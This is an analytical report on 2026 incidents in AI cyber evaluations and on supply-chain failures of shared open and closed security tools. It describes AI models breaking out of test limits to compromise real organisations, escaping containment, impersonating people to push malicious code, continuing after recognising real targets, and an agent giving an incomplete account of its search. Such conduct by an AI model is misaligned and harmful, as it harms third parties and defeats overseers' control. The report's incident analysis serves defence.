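| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system during a test. Nobody notices. |
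| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems. |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic starts its review, stops all cyber evaluations and identifies three incidents. |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the three affected organisations. |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI. |
| 30 July | Anthropic announces its three incidents. |
| 4 August | OpenAI announces its incident. Meta confirms one the same week. |
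| 9 September | Anthropic announces the January incident. |
| 18 September | News of Google's incidents becomes public. |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which it had compromised real organisations. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

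- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the company that shared the fictional target's name. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
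- In another run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

By the time of its announcement, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. It was still trying to reach the third.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic does not say how many of the 141,006 runs took place at Irregular, so the rate there could be much higher. Irregular puts it at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Even that rate matters to a firm that performs thousands of runs before each release. If it performed 5,000 runs for each of four laboratories, a rate of one in 10,000 would produce two incidents on average.

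OpenAI's case was simpler. According to OpenAI (2026), its model mistook the real website for part of the exercise, broke in through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, citing CNBC, reported that Meta learned of its incident from Irregular and promised a full account once it had the facts. Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* reported that, according to Google, the intrusions in its case ended before they did any damage.

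In its first review, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant records, and the agent missed a large batch. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026) reports that staff noticed the gap in August while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic then found the fourth incident, from January, and widened the search to about 481 million records, which turned up nothing else as serious. It attributed the gap to pressure to disclose quickly and admitted that it had believed Claude's account of the search without other evidence. All four incidents happened in evaluations run by the same partner.

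About six months passed after the first known break-in before anyone noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that neither company had properly checked for internet connections before the tests began or watched the logs in real time. Sharing a supplier should help in such cases, because one customer who spots a problem can warn the rest. If each of the four laboratories had a 50% chance of checking the connection before its first test, there would have been a 94% chance that at least one found the problem. None did, which suggests that they were relying on Irregular to check.

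The warning did spread quickly once Anthropic raised it. Irregular told OpenAI two days later, and *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all the relevant developers in late July. If each laboratory had used its own supplier with its own faulty settings, Anthropic's discovery would have led directly to only one repair.

### Irregular's explanation and its critics

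Irregular says the public disclosures all describe one underlying issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Irregular's claim of a single scenario. The three incidents had an open internet connection in common. The matching name explains why a model attacked one particular company, but not the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets.

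Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reported in November that Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, blamed human error and time pressure. He said the fix was straightforward and took less than a day. The time pressure is believable, because Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations, during which it may run thousands of simulations on several models. Laboratories racing to release models have little reason to give their testers longer, so some of the pressure described in the economic models may also affect the supplier.

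Omer Nevo, the firm's other founder, partly blames Anthropic. He told Globes that in the malicious package case, Anthropic had given the model instructions that Irregular could not see, and that these helped convince the model it was still in a simulation. Anthropic partly agrees. It describes a misunderstanding between the two companies and says better instructions about which systems were off limits might have prevented the incidents.

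Critics objected more to Irregular's explanation than to its original mistake. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* noted that Irregular never gave the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found three incompatible explanations for the matching name: that staff overlooked the real domain, that it was too obscure to find, and that new domains can appear after a test is designed. Irregular proposes to recheck its fictional names before each run, but Woodward argues that this directly addresses only the third explanation. He also pointed out that Irregular had given no dates, named nobody responsible for the repairs and offered nothing an outsider could check.

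Irregular defends its monitoring by saying that a test of hacking ability fills the logs with suspicious activity, which makes the one attack on a real target hard to spot. The difficulty is real, because the test asks for most of the actions that an ordinary security monitor would flag, and the incidents tended to come hundreds of steps into a run. However, Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec replied that spotting such actions is essentially the job Irregular sells, and that it should have solved the problem before offering the service. A simpler monitor could also have raised an alarm whenever a supposedly sealed machine contacted an outside address, regardless of what the model was doing.

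Confidentiality delayed public knowledge of how many customers the fault had affected. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients had had the problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Later that month, it said it had waited to publish until all relevant customers had commented. Google had not yet commented publicly, although Irregular had told the relevant developers in July. Each laboratory decided for itself when to speak, and the public learned of the fourth laboratory about seven weeks after the first announcement.

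Irregular doesn't seem to have lost customers over the failure. Nevo says that none has left and that relations with them have grown stronger. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is plausible, because few organisations can do this work. A buyer with few alternatives can demand changes from a supplier more easily than it can leave. Semafor reported that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

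### Similar failures without Irregular

If Irregular were the whole problem, laboratories could solve it by hiring somebody else. Two other incidents that summer suggest otherwise.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was running its own test, and its models escaped by finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them. In the Irregular case, the way out was already open.

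The UK AI Security Institute had a third kind of failure between 25 and 28 July. It had deliberately given models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI's account lists 19 events in which models exceeded the test's limits, two of them involving its own GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 mistook a real open-source project for part of the exercise. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* describes how the model posed as several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute told The Record that its investigation had found no harm.

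| | Irregular | UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI (Hugging Face) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | A supplier to several laboratories | A government body | The laboratory itself |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Blocked, but the models got around the block |
| Who first noticed | A customer, about six months after the first known incident | The institute's own monitoring, within three days | The victim |

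In each of these cases, the models were capable enough to break into real systems, the testers had switched off some safeguards, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop the models in time. Vague instructions contributed at both Irregular and the institute. Anthropic's prompt didn't limit where Claude could look for the hidden information, and the institute hadn't told the agents what they could do online. Shared habits like this make separate suppliers less independent than they look. The problem also extends well beyond evaluation suppliers. thezvi's *What Also Happened* quotes a later notice in which OpenAI said it had alerted dozens of third parties to possible harm from its models.

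The institute handled its failure much better than Irregular did. It contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it, and within about a week published a 35-page report that named the models and counted the events. It was still partly at fault because it began the test without adequate live monitoring, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. But its report shows that an evaluator can publish a useful account without revealing how to repeat the attacks.

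Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Under the new rules:

1. The environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
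2. Testers have the model look for ways out of the environment under close supervision before the real test begins.
3. Testers confirm that the task is solvable, because a model that cannot reach its intended target often looks for another one.
4. The instructions state what is in and out of bounds, as orders. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if somebody has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
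5. A monitor that knows the limits of the exercise watches each run and ends it if the model goes beyond them.

If the first check, the instructions and the monitor each independently fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. The real rate will be higher because their failures can be related. A supplier that wrongly believes a machine is offline may also tell the monitor not to expect any outside traffic. Still, these rules address a danger that would remain after changing suppliers.

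### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

Hugging Face encountered a different weakness of closed tools while investigating the July attack. Its investigators wanted AI models to help them go through more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests, which had to include large amounts of real attack material.

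The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, identify which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They estimate that this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the records from being sent to an outside provider, as they would have been if a hosted model had accepted the job.

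OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards, so the filters that blocked the victim's investigators did not stop the attacker. Hugging Face drew a more cautious lesson than the backers of the Open Secure AI Alliance, writing that the experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

The argument for the filters is that they also stop people who are planning attacks. A victim's request to explain how some malicious code works looks much the same as a request from someone who wants to improve the code. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did in the Irregular tests. That is the company's own judgement, but if it is right, the incidents are examples of what the filters normally prevent.

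Suppose 99 of every 100 people who submit attack records are defenders and the provider cannot tell them apart from the attacker. Refusing everyone reduces harm only if helping the attacker would do more than 99 times as much damage as helping one defender would prevent. Both sides can also turn to an open model. If GLM-5.2 is nearly as good for the purpose, refusal does little to defenders beyond delaying them, but it also does little to hinder attackers. Refusal matters most when the hosted model can do something no open model can, which is also when mistakenly refusing defenders hurts them most.

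Trusted-access programmes are meant to avoid this choice by identifying defenders beforehand. An applicant proves who they are and what work they do, and the provider relaxes some filters on that account. The provider can still monitor or close the account. OpenAI introduced one such programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Anthropic gives some early-access partners models with reduced safeguards for defensive work, and is writing rules for partners who use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards.

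Such a programme could have helped Hugging Face if the company had already been enrolled with suitable permissions. A company that applies during an attack may wait for approval while the attacker continues. The provider decides who counts as a defender, which could exclude a volunteer who maintains a small project or a researcher in a country the provider doesn't serve. A trusted account is also worth stealing, because it gives a thief the model without the filters.

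Trusted access also doesn't solve the data problem, because the records still go to the provider. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before they need it. That is good advice for companies with the hardware and staff. A small firm probably has neither, so a trusted account, or a security contractor who has one, may be more realistic. A large company could reasonably arrange both its own model and trusted access, in case either is unavailable.

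### When a provider ends a service

A provider can withdraw a whole tool as well as refuse individual requests. Jigsaw has announced that it will close Perspective, its free service for scoring abusive comments, at the end of 2026. Perspective's users have much more time to find a replacement than Smyte's customers, who had 30 minutes when Twitter cut them off.

Scores from different classifiers don't mean the same thing. If a newspaper hides any comment that Perspective scores above 0.8, then switches to another classifier and keeps the same threshold, it could hide three times as many comments or almost none. To avoid this, it can score 5,000 of its own comments with both tools while Perspective still works, choose a threshold for the new tool that flags a similar share, and have moderators read the comments on which the tools disagree. Once Perspective closes, the newspaper can make this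 comparison only with Perspective scores it has saved.

Researchers lose more, because many of them used Perspective to take measurements. RealToxicityPrompts, a well-known test of whether language models produce abusive text, relies on its scores. After the closure, nobody will be able to score a new model on exactly the same scale. Old measurements were already hard to repeat while the service was running. In 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of a widely used set of models with a newer version of Perspective, and the models' ranking changed. A downloadable classifier would have avoided both problems, because researchers could have kept the version they started with.

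Jigsaw published large sets of labelled comments, and other developers have trained open classifiers on them. Those classifiers can replace Perspective for some uses, though they won't reproduce its scores exactly. Publishing the data has therefore reduced the effect of shutting the service down, even though the service was never open.

### CrowdStrike and the speed of updates

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a closed program that watches computers for signs of attack. This caused the largest supplier failure of recent years, though it had nothing to do with AI models. The update required Falcon to check 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20. Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing value.

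Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but it included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair the machines that had already crashed, often one at a time.

CrowdStrike had tools for checking updates to its Falcon software, but a bug in one of them let a faulty update through. Many customers had chosen to run an older version of Falcon so that others would meet any problems first. That setting applied only to the program itself, not to the frequent updates that defined what it looked for, so these customers received the faulty update too.

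A staged release would have made the greatest difference. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to a random 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have had to wait an hour for protection against new attacks. That seems a small drawback for most updates, and a supplier could shorten the wait when an attack is already under way.

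A hosted safety classifier can fail in the same way. If its provider released a version that mistakenly gave every message a high score, every platform that automatically blocks messages above a threshold would start blocking nearly everything within minutes. If the scores were mistakenly low instead, the platforms would let abuse through and might not notice for days. A platform can protect itself by sending the classifier a few hundred messages with known labels every hour and switching to a backup if the scores change sharply.

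Attackers can use one supplier to reach many organisations. João (2026), in *The Internet Brief #2*, reports that on 16 November 2026 a flaw in Optimizely, a service for testing versions of web pages, let an attacker put malicious code on the websites of more than 178 organisations in one day. He adds that most big outages that look like attacks are self-inflicted, caused by things such as bad updates and configuration errors. On that evidence, a company choosing a supplier should ask at least as much about how the supplier releases changes as about how it keeps intruders out.

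### Closure or concentration?

One way to separate the two causes is to imagine each failure with only one of them removed.

| Failure | If the tool had been open, with the same users | If it had stayed closed, with few users |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | The connection would probably still have been open | The error would have reached one laboratory |
| Hugging Face's investigation | Its staff could have run the model themselves | The filters would still have blocked the work |
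| Perspective | Users could have kept a copy | Each remaining user would still have had to replace it |
| CrowdStrike | The update would still have crashed machines, unless customers had tested it first | Far fewer machines would have crashed at once |

Most of the damage in the CrowdStrike case happened because so many customers depended on one supplier. Customers also lacked control over when the update arrived, and a supplier can give them that control without publishing its code. Reading the source code would not have helped them, because they had only minutes to react. An open tool that updates itself automatically carries the same risk, as users of the scanner Trivy discovered.

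The problems with Perspective and the blocked investigation both happened because the tools were closed. Concentration among suppliers made the blocked investigation somewhat worse, because a choice of providers helps less when they all follow similar policies. Hugging Face tried more than one hosted model, and their filters behaved alike.

Irregular is the hardest case to classify. Publishing the code of its test environment would have shown how the environment was meant to work, but the fault lay in the settings of particular machines. A lack of shared information between Irregular and Anthropic did contribute, however. Irregular could not see all of Anthropic's instructions, and Anthropic did not know the true state of Irregular's network, so neither had all the information needed to notice that the model had been told something false. They could have solved this without making anything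 public, by showing each other their settings or letting an outside auditor review both confidentially.

Because four laboratories relied on the same supplier, the mistake affected all of them. A second supplier would have limited the damage, but it would also have needed access to unreleased models with their safeguards switched off, creating another place where the models could escape or be stolen. A laboratory could instead keep one main supplier and have a different team inspect the network before each round of tests, which would add an independent check without another copy of the model.

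Keeping tools and suppliers closed did the most harm after the incidents, when outsiders could not find out how many there had been or whom they had affected. Laboratories could fix this by writing contracts that require a supplier that finds a fault in a shared environment to tell every customer within a day and publish the number of customers and incidents within, say, 30 days. The supplier could leave out the victims' names and the details of the attacks. Under such a rule, the public would have known by the end of August that a fourth laboratory was involved.

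## Failures of shared open tools

Open tools have suppliers too, and some of their worst failures have spread through those suppliers. The best-documented recent case involves Trivy, which scans ordinary software for known vulnerabilities, and LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models from many companies. Neither is an AI safety tool in the narrow sense. But developers install safety tools such as Inspect and garak from the same public registry as LiteLLM, and a tool that tests models from several companies has to hold a key for each company, as LiteLLM does.

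### From one stolen credential to LiteLLM

Many developers run Trivy automatically whenever they build a new version of a product, often on machines that also hold the keys for publishing it. In March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP used Trivy to steal those keys.

In late February, an attacker stole a powerful access token from the Trivy project. Aqua Security, the company that runs Trivy, disclosed the theft on 1 March and began to replace its credentials. It later admitted in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that it had missed some. According to the official vulnerability record, reproduced in Mondoo (2026), the attacker could also have used an old credential to copy the new ones, because Aqua took a few days to cancel the old ones.

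On 19 March TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. TeamPCP also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub, so developers who asked for an old, trusted version got malicious code. The malicious code stole data before the real scan ran, so users still saw the results they expected.

LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy to check their software. According to OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), the developers' system always downloaded the newest version. The malicious version stole the token that LiteLLM's chief executive used to publish releases on PyPI, the main public registry of Python software. On 24 March, TeamPCP used the token to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stole keys from their users. Three days later it did the same to Telnyx, a library for phone and messaging services, probably with a token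 it had stolen through LiteLLM.

The times below come from Aqua, PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), and Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), which covers the copies of Trivy on Docker's download site.

| Malicious item | How long users could download it |
|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| trivy-action | 12 hours |
| Copies of Trivy on Docker's site | 3 days 7 hours |
| LiteLLM | 2 hours 32 minutes |
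| Telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes |

Aqua said it had contained the attack within three hours, although by its own figures trivy-action stayed dangerous until the next morning. On 22 March the attacker got back in, posted more malicious copies on Docker's site and published some of Aqua's internal code.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that malicious versions of the library were available for about 40 minutes, and many later reports repeat that figure. PyPI's longer estimate is more plausible because PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of those versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be about 3,000 downloads a minute, but users normally install all versions of LiteLLM combined only about 1,700 times a minute.

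### How far the theft reached

Download counts do not show how many organisations lost secrets. In August 2026 the security company CloudSEK (2026) published a list of more than 2,500 organisations that may have lost secrets, based on about 434,000 files the attackers had captured. Its report calls these files "pipelines", meaning automated systems for building software, but the company told The Hacker News (2026) that the figure counts files and thefts, not distinct pipelines, and that neither total is a count of victims. CloudSEK also sells a service that monitors such exposure. Corgea (2026) cites another analysis of the same disclosure, which found 78,330 secrets at 2,186 organisations, or about 36 each.

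Most of the organisations were exposed through Trivy, not LiteLLM. SOCRadar (2026) found that 95% of them appeared in the data before the malicious LiteLLM releases existed, so only about 125 of the 2,500 first appeared on or after 24 March.

Few victims have come forward. One is the European Commission, which received the malicious scanner as a routine update. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded that on 19 March the attackers used the scanner to get a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. The Commission's first alerts came five days later. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some messages, from websites belonging to as many as 71 clients of the Commission's web-hosting service. Another criminal group published the data on 28 March.

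Mercor, a start-up that hires experts to help train AI models, confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers and cites unconfirmed reports that the attackers may have obtained customers' datasets and details of secret projects. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) adds that Meta halted its work with Mercor. Like Irregular, Mercor serves several laboratories, so a fault in an open library could have exposed secrets at several closed companies. The Record reported that Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected firms, though it had no obvious way to count the others.

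Checkmarx, which also makes security scanners, said attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to get into its code and publish malicious software under its name.

A key copied during those few hours in March works until its owner replaces it. In July the FBI warned that criminals would probably use the stolen credentials long after the theft.

### What openness contributed

Openness did help the first thief. In February an automated account proposed a change to Trivy, as anyone may do with an open project. Trivy's system for testing proposals ran the account's code on a machine that held the project's secrets. Because the system's settings were public, the account could search GitHub for projects that had made this well-known mistake. It tried seven projects and got into five. According to OpenSourceMalware, nobody has confirmed whether TeamPCP controlled the account or used someone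 else's break-in.

A closed project would not have run a stranger's code this way, but an open project can keep accepting proposals and test them on machines that hold no secrets.

The March attacks depended on access to publishing releases. LiteLLM's attacker had a real publishing token, so the malicious code bypassed review, the public source code stayed clean, and the usual checks that a download is intact all passed. Signatures would have added little protection, at least for Trivy. Phoenix Security warns that the attack also exposed the key Aqua had used to sign software since 2019.

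Closed suppliers also have publishing keys and release systems that attackers can target. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an official update from SolarWinds, which makes a closed program for managing networks. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and about nine months passed before one of them, the security firm FireEye, noticed the attack.

An outsider noticed the LiteLLM attack much sooner, partly by luck. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, which uses LiteLLM in its product, found his computer crashing after a plug-in installed the new version without his asking. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) attributes the crash to a bug in the malicious code. Without the bug, the theft could have gone on much longer.

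Openness helped more once people knew where to look. FutureSearch saw that LiteLLM's public code had no release matching the one on PyPI, a strong sign that somebody had bypassed the normal process. By 20 March, the day after the Trivy attack, Rami McCarthy of the security company Wiz had published a timeline on his own website, *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), which listed the evidence and the questions he could not answer. StepSecurity (2026) pieced together the same events from GitHub's public activity records, which remained available after somebody deleted the discussion where people had been sharing information.

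Fake accounts also disrupted the public discussion. Within about 30 seconds, 96 of them filled one Trivy thread with empty praise and buried the technical messages. Outsiders also depended on Aqua to learn what had happened inside its systems, and according to blog.stephane-robert.info (2026), the company didn't publish a usefully detailed account until 13 days after the attack. Even so, independent researchers understood this failure within days, whereas some of Irregular's customers still hadn't spoken publicly weeks after the first announcement.

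An attack on a safety tool might be harder to notice. Someone who could publish a new version of an evaluation tool could change how it scores answers, so that a few more dangerous replies pass. The change wouldn't crash anyone's computer, so several evaluators might publish wrong results before anyone compared them with results from another tool.

### Who escaped

Some users were safe because they had pinned the tool, meaning they had set their systems to keep using one version instead of fetching the newest. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were not pinned. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run package used pinned components, so its users were not affected, although LiteLLM's developers were, having not pinned Trivy.

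Developers who had pinned trivy-action to the hash of the old code were safe, because TeamPCP could not change that hash. Developers who had pinned a version label could still get the malicious code, because the group had moved nearly all the labels to it.

PyPI recommends a less strict rule called a cooldown, under which a system ignores any release less than, say, three days old. This would have blocked the malicious versions of both LiteLLM and Telnyx, but it also delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them. If everyone waits three days, no user will discover an attack on the first day because their computer crashed. Cooldowns therefore depend on researchers who inspect new releases without installing them on important machines, and that work needs funding.

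Aqua's commercial customers already had something like a cooldown. Trivy's code is open, but Aqua alone controls its official releases. Aqua also sells a version that comes out later than the free one, after a security review, and says the malicious code never reached it. But Aqua's commercial systems were not completely separate from the open project. OpenSourceMalware traced the exposure of Aqua's internal code to an automated account that had full control of both the public and private code collections.

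Aqua had an ordinary business reason for this arrangement, but it exposed people who used Trivy for free to new dangers first. The open licence did not help them, because nobody can set up a rival version of a scanner in three hours. A rule requiring two people at different organisations to approve each release would have helped more, because one stolen credential would not have been enough to publish a release. The rule would also have slowed urgent fixes.

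### Heartbleed and XZ Utils

An open tool can fail through a coding mistake as well as through stolen credentials. OpenSSL is free software that much of the web uses to encrypt traffic. From March 2012 it contained a flaw, later called Heartbleed, that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and keys. Anyone could inspect the code, but the flaw remained for two years. In spring 2014 researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently, within weeks of each other. The internet research firm Netcraft estimated that about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable.

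OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Under Anderson's result, openness improves security only through the testing that people actually do, and thousands of companies had left OpenSSL's testing to others. After the disclosure, large technology companies began paying for its maintenance through the Linux Foundation. ROOST's shortage of engineers suggests that shared safety tools could easily end up in the position OpenSSL was in before the disclosure.

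XZ Utils, a compression library included in most versions of the Linux operating system, failed because of misplaced trust. Its maintainer was an unpaid volunteer with little time for the project. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years and gradually became a second maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan published a release with a hidden way to break into other people's computers.

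Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who had no part in the project, found it about five weeks later while investigating why logins to a test machine took half a second longer than they should. As with LiteLLM, part of the malicious code was in the release but not in the public source, so someone who only read the source would have missed it. Freund could still trace the delay to its cause because he had the code. A customer of a closed product could have done little more than report a slow login. The malicious version had reached only test editions of the main Linux systems, so his discovery prevented an attack that could have been far larger than TeamPCP's.

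Getting more help for overworked maintainers is the obvious remedy for failures like Heartbleed, but it makes attacks like the one on XZ Utils easier. Jia Tan carried out that attack after offering to help an overworked maintainer. Paying a known engineer is safer than accepting a stranger's free labour, although a patient attacker can also apply for a job. Projects can also require a second person to check each finished release against the public source, which might have caught the XZ Utils attack and would have caught the one on LiteLLM.

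### Imitations and the sites that host them

Attackers can target a tool's users by posting a fake copy, without breaking into the tool itself. In 2026 the security company HiddenLayer reported finding a malicious copy on Hugging Face of OpenAI's privacy filter, an open tool that removes personal details from text. The people most likely to download such a filter have private data to protect, which makes them attractive targets.

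Open licences make imitations harder to recognise. Developers often post legitimate copies of an open model that they have compressed or trained further, so an unfamiliar account name is not proof of fraud. Download counts are little help, because an attacker can inflate them. Users can protect themselves by following the link from the maker's website and comparing the file's hash with the one published there. A company that offers only a hosted classifier publishes no weights for anyone to imitate, though criminals can still create a fake website or a fake program for connecting to the service.

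Hugging Face and PyPI can protect many users at once by removing a malicious file. After 13 users reported the malicious LiteLLM versions, PyPI stopped all new downloads of them with a single decision. But if a host fails, changes its rules or lets in an attacker, it affects thousands of otherwise unrelated tools that depend on it. During the first break-in at Trivy, the attacker deleted 178 past releases from GitHub, and anyone who hadn't saved a copy could no longer get them there.

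In September 2026 NVIDIA confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, as The Next Web reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*. NVIDIA backs garak and also develops its own models, so if the purchase goes through, it will own the site where its competitors publish, much as OpenAI owns Promptfoo.

NVIDIA has a strong reason to keep the site open, because more open models mean more demand for its chips. The greater risk is probably that it will favour its own tools in search results, or make them work best on its own hardware, rather than remove rival tools. Outsiders could measure any favouritism in search results by recording the rankings before and after the sale.

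Anyone who depends on an open classifier can prepare for worse failures with little effort by storing a copy of the weights with its hash and occasionally checking that the copy still runs. A project can also publish on two sites with different owners.

### Open and closed failures side by side

The table includes SolarWinds because it is the proprietary case most like Trivy. It omits the imitation of OpenAI's privacy filter because OpenAI's own tool did not fail.

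| Case | Cause | Time to detection | Who could investigate | Who could switch away | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy (open) | Partly replaced credentials | Hours | Anyone, except inside Aqua's systems | Users, to an older version | A detailed timeline, but no count of victims |
| LiteLLM (open) | Publishing token stolen through Trivy | 79 minutes to the first report | Anyone | Users, to an older version | The cause, versions and number of downloads |
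| Heartbleed (open) | Coding mistake and too few maintainers | Two years | Anyone | Users, to a repaired version | The flaw and the repair |
| XZ Utils (open) | Dishonest maintainer | Five weeks | Anyone | Users, to an older version | The malicious code, but not who wrote it |
| Irregular (closed) | Internet connection left open | Six months | Irregular and its customers | Few, for lack of alternatives | Some incidents, but no total |
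| CrowdStrike (closed) | Faulty update | Minutes | CrowdStrike, with partial evidence from customers | Nobody in time | The cause and number of machines |
| SolarWinds (closed) | Attackers altered an update | Nine months | SolarWinds, victims and hired experts | Customers, slowly | The method and a maximum number of customers |
| Perspective (closed) | Owner ended the service | Announced in advance | Nobody outside Jigsaw | Users, with new thresholds | The closing date |
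| Hugging Face's investigation (closed) | Providers' filters refused the work | Immediately | Only the providers | Hugging Face, to an open model | Hugging Face's account |

How quickly people noticed a failure depended more on its symptoms than on the licence. The CrowdStrike update and the malicious LiteLLM release crashed computers, and people noticed within hours at most. The failures that took months or years to find gave users no obvious sign. The open cases look better in the columns on who could investigate and who could switch. That difference will probably hold in other cases, because with open tools outsiders have the code and their own copies.

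These nine cases do not show how often either kind of tool fails. They are well known because they were serious or instructive, and nobody has counted the tools that worked without trouble in the same years. Four failures among 10,000 open tools would be a lower rate than one failure among 1,000 closed tools. Failures in closed tools are also easier to hide. If outsiders learn of 90% of serious failures in open tools but only 30% in closed ones, equal numbers of known failures would mean that closed tools had three times as many serious failures.

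To compare the rates of serious failure in open and closed safety tools, researchers would have to choose the tools in advance, define what counts as serious, and record every such failure over several years. If 1% of one kind and 2% of the other failed each year, a one-year study would need about 2,300 tools of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There may not be that many closed safety tools, so researchers would have to follow fewer tools for longer. They would also need the owners of closed tools to report failures that outsiders couldn't see.
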